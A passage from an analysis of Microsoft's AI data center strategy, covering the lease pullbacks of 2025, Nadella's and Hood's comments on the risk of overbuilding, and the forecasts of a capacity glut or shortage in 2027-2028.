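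The $51 billion that Microsoft added to its backlog between March and June 2026 is better evidence of a broader customer base. Hood said all of it came from customers other than the frontier model companies. The total then stayed flat through September while OpenAI was using up its commitment, so the backlog from everyone else probably still grew a little.

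## The canceled leases and the risk of building too much

In February 2025, the month after Brad Smith announced the $80 billion plan, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft was canceling data center leases in the United States. Shares in European companies that supply power equipment fell on the news. Investors saw Microsoft as a leader in selling AI services, so the cancellations could mean that it now expected less demand for them.

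### What TD Cowen's analysts found

The analysts, Michael Elias, Cooper Belanger and Gregory Williams, relied on channel checks, or asking a company's suppliers what it is ordering and canceling. These checks can reveal a change of plan months before it appears in the company's accounts. But the sources are usually anonymous, see only their own dealings with the company, and often don't know why its plans changed.

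Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) report in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* that, according to an analyst note, Microsoft had voided leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of capacity. It had also stopped turning preliminary agreements, called statements of qualifications, into leases. It had let more than a gigawatt of agreements on larger sites expire, walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each, and moved some planned overseas spending back to the United States. The canceled leases made the headlines but were a small part of the pullback. Microsoft had apparently never signed final leases for most of the capacity it gave up.

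On March 26 the same analysts estimated that Microsoft had pulled back from a total of 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over six months, as Babu and Lamba (2025) reported in *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. Google was taking over some of the capacity abroad, and Meta some of it in the United States. According to an earlier Reuters version of the story, Microsoft had canceled or postponed some existing leases and decided not to sign some new ones. The six months began in late September 2024, which fits Dylan Patel's account of a pause in the second half of that year.

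Microsoft now adds about two gigawatts of capacity in six months. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* played down the February cancellations as about 1 percent of an estimated 20 gigawatts of leased power. That estimate is hard to believe, since SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft's entire capacity to reach only 9.5 gigawatts by 2028.

### What Microsoft confirmed

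Microsoft declined to comment on the February note but said that it "may strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas" and that its $80 billion plan was on track. The trade publication DCD (2025) noted that Microsoft repeated the wording about pacing in March. The company did not deny the cancellations either time.

Microsoft did confirm some pauses. It stopped early work on later phases of its Wisconsin campus while the first phase went ahead, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*. In April it confirmed that it was halting a $1 billion project in Licking County, Ohio, and would keep two of the three sites as farmland, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data center operations, wrote that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects," according to the construction magazine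 ENR, and said that projects of this size need adjusting as the company learns more about its customers.

Microsoft had also halted talks or delayed sites in Indonesia, Britain, Australia, Illinois and North Dakota, according to unnamed sources in Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025).

### Oversupply, OpenAI or routine adjustment

TD Cowen's analysts first thought that Microsoft had arranged for more capacity than it needed, though they stressed that this was their interpretation. They suspected that the excess was mainly in areas where capacity was "not fungible to cloud," according to IT Brew's *Microsoft disinvestment in AI data centers has some in tech industry wondering*. Nadella later implied that some of the sites he gave up were unsuited to other work. Three days after their first assessment, the analysts added that OpenAI was moving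 work to other suppliers, including Oracle, which left total demand for rented data centers about the same. By March they considered Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training the main cause of the pullback, but they still described an oversupply "relative to its current demand forecast."

Microsoft ran short of capacity after canceling the leases. If it had overestimated demand in general, it should soon have had spare machines and cut its spending. "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," Hood said in October 2025, as Directions on Microsoft reported. Nadella planned to increase AI capacity by 80 percent in that fiscal year. The shortage is better evidence against oversupply than the 65 percent rise in capital spending, because much of that money went to servers, and some of the dropped buildings would not have opened for years.

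The analysts' channel checks may still have accurately reflected what Microsoft believed at the time, since Hood was forecasting an early end to the shortage. If so, Microsoft's own forecast was wrong.

The OpenAI explanation implied that OpenAI would buy capacity elsewhere, that other companies would want the sites, and that the rest of Microsoft's cloud business would keep growing. All three happened. *Microsoft pulls back on data centers from Chicago to Jakarta*, by Ford, Lim and colleagues, quotes CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, calling the pullback "pretty localized" and pointing to Microsoft's changed relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer, so Intrator had a reason to reassure investors, but Nadella later gave a similar account.

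Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought the canceled leases looked like "business as usual." A company spending $80 billion a year would naturally move in and out of leases, he wrote, and Microsoft had never officially signed many of these. His view implied that the changes were scattered and would not reduce total spending, and Microsoft did keep to its plan. The Wisconsin campus also fits his view, because it became the Fairwater site that opened in 2026. But Klein was responding to the February note, before anyone had reported the 2-gigawatt total. The Ohio decision also looks abrupt. Microsoft called off the project in late March, after the city of Heath had signed agreements in January to improve roads and water lines for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's Data Center Pause Caught Ohio Officials by Surprise* (2025).

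OpenAI's departure probably explains most of the retreat, and Microsoft's low forecast of its own needs made the retreat larger. Routine adjustment can explain some of the individual sites but not 2 gigawatts in six months.

### Nadella expects the industry to overbuild

In the same week as TD Cowen's first note, Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview titled *Satya Nadella* that "there will be overbuild." He said that, as in the dot-com era, everyone had heard that the world needed more computing and energy, and companies and governments would race to supply it. He was "thrilled" that he would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because the construction would bring prices down. Microsoft both owns and rents data centers, so on this view a glut would help it as a renter but hurt it as an owner.

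To avoid building too much, Nadella used Microsoft's revenue from inference to guide construction. He said supply and demand did not have to match at every moment, but a company had to show that its earlier investment was meeting current demand before it invested more, "maybe exponentially even."

Nadella set a much harder test for AI as a whole, which was that the world economy should grow at 10 percent a year instead of the usual 3 percent or so. He dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached artificial general intelligence as "nonsensical benchmark hacking." Patel pointed out that 10 percent growth in a $100 trillion economy would add $10 trillion a year, so a company that expected this should perhaps spend $800 billion instead of $80 billion. Nadella accepted the logic but said that building first and hoping customers would come could "go off the rails completely." When Patel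 mentioned the railway booms of the Industrial Revolution, in which builders did not wait for ticket revenue, Nadella replied that "there was a lot of money lost."

Microsoft has followed the revenue rule only loosely. In fiscal 2026 its capex rose by 65 percent and Azure's revenue by 41 percent, so spending grew faster than the sales it was meant to follow. But in the quarter to September 2026, capex rose by 30 percent from a year earlier and Azure's revenue by 48 percent. The accounting change and late deliveries of rented capacity held down that capex figure, so the true gap was smaller. Nadella's rule allows spending to run ahead of revenue for a while, but he did not say for how long.

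By July 2026 Nadella was saying that the fate of the AI boom depended on economic growth. The CNN host Fareed Zakaria asked him whether AI was in a bubble, noting that OpenAI had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars while earning a fraction of that. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not deny it. He said that AI had to produce growth across the whole economy, or "we're not going to have this movie end well." By that standard, Microsoft can be short of computing today because AI companies and their customers are spending heavily, and the industry can still have built too much if that spending never makes the wider economy more productive.

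### Whether leases will be cheap in 2027 and 2028

Nadella's forecast of cheap leases is for 2027 and 2028, so it could still come true, but late 2026 looks very different from what he described. Oracle says even old chips still rent at a premium. Hood cited prices in the spot market, where buyers rent capacity at short notice, as a sign of the shortage. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times (2026) reports that Microsoft has committed more than $80 billion to outside computing and that some of its managers are unhappy with the neoclouds' high prices and late deliveries. Microsoft made these commitments during a shortage rather than waiting to lease cheaply in a glut.

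Morgan Stanley expects the shortage to get worse, with demand exceeding new supply by 5 gigawatts in 2027 (56 against 51) and by 18 gigawatts in 2028 (86 against 68), according to *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026). If the forecast is right, Nadella will face a seller's market in the two years when he was looking forward to leasing capacity.

Microsoft has kept some freedom to wait and seek similar capacity later if prices fall. It turned down an option for 700 megawatts from Nscale in Texas, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports*. Securities Times reports that Microsoft also withdrew from a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia. Together these come to about 2 gigawatts, the same as TD Cowen's total for 2025, and again Microsoft mostly gave up options and preliminary agreements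 rather than signed leases.

In October, Microsoft confirmed a third withdrawal, from a British project with Nscale, as AFP reported in *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Microsoft left because of a delay in getting electricity, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, and not because of weak demand. The roughly $3 billion project might not have had power until the 2030s.

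### Hood's plan for a glut

On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein Research asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too many data centers or chips, and how it would cope with rising component prices.

Hood said that demand currently exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment." If that changed, she said, Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, which are now its largest expense and take less time to obtain than buildings. Spending on land and buildings was smaller but also flexible, because the company could reschedule much of the construction or install the chips in stages. She also said that Microsoft had customers in many countries and industries, and that its own products could use capacity that Azure's customers did not want. Every company faced the same price increases, she said, and Microsoft was trying to offset them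 through efficiency. Its newer contracts reflected the higher costs.

Nadella then said that "all of us are reading this 1873 as the book to be read." He did not elaborate, but in 1873 the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds to finance the Northern Pacific Railway, and the panic that followed bankrupted dozens of railroads. For Nadella, the lesson was to have the right products and a broad mix of customers, and to "run an efficient railroad." He said there would be ups and downs, but that the long-term shift to AI was clear.

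The railroads of 1873 depended on borrowed money, whereas Microsoft pays for most of its construction with cash from its business. The neoclouds that supply it and the AI labs that buy from it are closer to the Northern Pacific, because they depend far more on lenders and investors. Railroad tracks were still useful decades after the crash, and data center buildings may be too, but Microsoft expects its servers to last only six years.

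Hood's main claim can be checked against the quarter from April to June 2026, when about two thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion in capex, or $27.3 billion, went to short-lived assets. Halving those purchases would have saved about $13.7 billion and cut capex by a third, without canceling any buildings. In the next quarter, short-lived assets were about three quarters of $45.2 billion, so halving them would have saved about $17 billion, or nearly 38 percent. The shift from buildings to servers has therefore made Microsoft's spending easier to cut.

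### What Microsoft could not cut

Slowing new orders doesn't reduce the cost of chips that Microsoft already owns. Spread over six years, the $27.3 billion it spent on short-lived assets in that quarter will reduce profit by about $4.5 billion a year. Four such quarters of spending would reduce it by about $18 billion a year, whether or not customers rented the machines. Microsoft could sell or redeploy some of them, but the price of used chips would probably fall in a glut.

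Microsoft would also still owe rent on its signed leases, unless a contract allowed it to leave or the landlord failed to deliver. The $80 billion in outside computing that Securities Times reported is probably just as hard to get out of, though Microsoft can let individual contracts expire, as it did with Oracle. Microsoft cited delays in power and facilities as grounds for voiding some of the leases it canceled in 2025, according to TD Cowen analysts cited by Data Center Frontier. It could not use that reason against a landlord who delivered on time, so the cancellations do not prove that it can easily leave signed leases.

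Hood's plan also covers only Microsoft's purchases, but a glut would depend on how much the whole industry builds. If competitors kept adding capacity after Microsoft stopped, Microsoft would have to charge less for computing on machines it had already installed. Its broad customer base would help only partly, because about a third of the backlog comes from OpenAI.

### The case that a glut is coming

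Mark MacCarthy, who writes on technology policy, says the shortage of AI data centers is real but temporary. He expects the industry to repeat what happened with the railroads and the early internet, when investors paid for more construction than customers could support and prices then collapsed. Each company builds because it expects a good return, but together they may cause a crash, which he expects to be large enough to damage the wider economy. His argument is harder to answer than the oversupply theory of 2025 because it does not require Microsoft to have any idle machines today.

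Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had made a similar point in March 2025, saying he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble." According to DCD, he said companies were building ahead of the demand they could see. The later shortage of capacity suggests his warning was premature. Despite his concern, Alibaba itself planned to spend $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

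The AI labs' spending commitments strengthen the skeptics' case. MacCarthy writes that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on computing over about a decade, or roughly $52 billion a year. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but Fortune reported in November that it took in another $17 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate its revenue would exceed the average yearly commitment, but it also has to pay staff and other costs, and it made an operating loss in the quarter. The labs can meet their commitments if they keep growing or can keep raising money, but their ability to raise money has become less certain.

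Lenders have become more cautious. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. He estimates that AI investment is reaching 3.6 percent of US economic output, compared with a peak of 2.2 percent for the railroads. He expects the data centers to get built, but more slowly. Large companies are under strain too. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, as Herrera reported, and its shares fell.

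In November the worry spread through the stock market. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Investors also sold shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of Microsoft's suppliers, according to Securities Times. Some feared that the new Congress would investigate technology companies and make them pay for upgrades to the electricity grid. Falling share prices make it more expensive for neoclouds and AI labs to raise money, though they are not evidence that customers want less computing.

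Microsoft's own figures only weakly support the skeptics. New orders from business customers fell 12 percent in the quarter to September 2026, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布"炸裂"业绩* (2026). The drop was mainly due to an unusually large Azure order a year earlier, and Azure's growth sped up even as orders fell.

Tighter lending and local opposition could also prevent the glut that MacCarthy predicts, because they slow construction. MacCarthy himself reports that Texas and New York have halted new AI data centers and that developers have canceled $260 billion of projects in 2026. SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects capacity to double in 2027. If tighter lending causes neoclouds to run out of money before the AI labs do, fewer data centers will be built and the shortage will last. If the labs run out first, buildings already under construction will open with too few tenants. Microsoft might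 then get the cheap leases Nadella predicted, but it would have less demand from OpenAI and Anthropic to fill the space.
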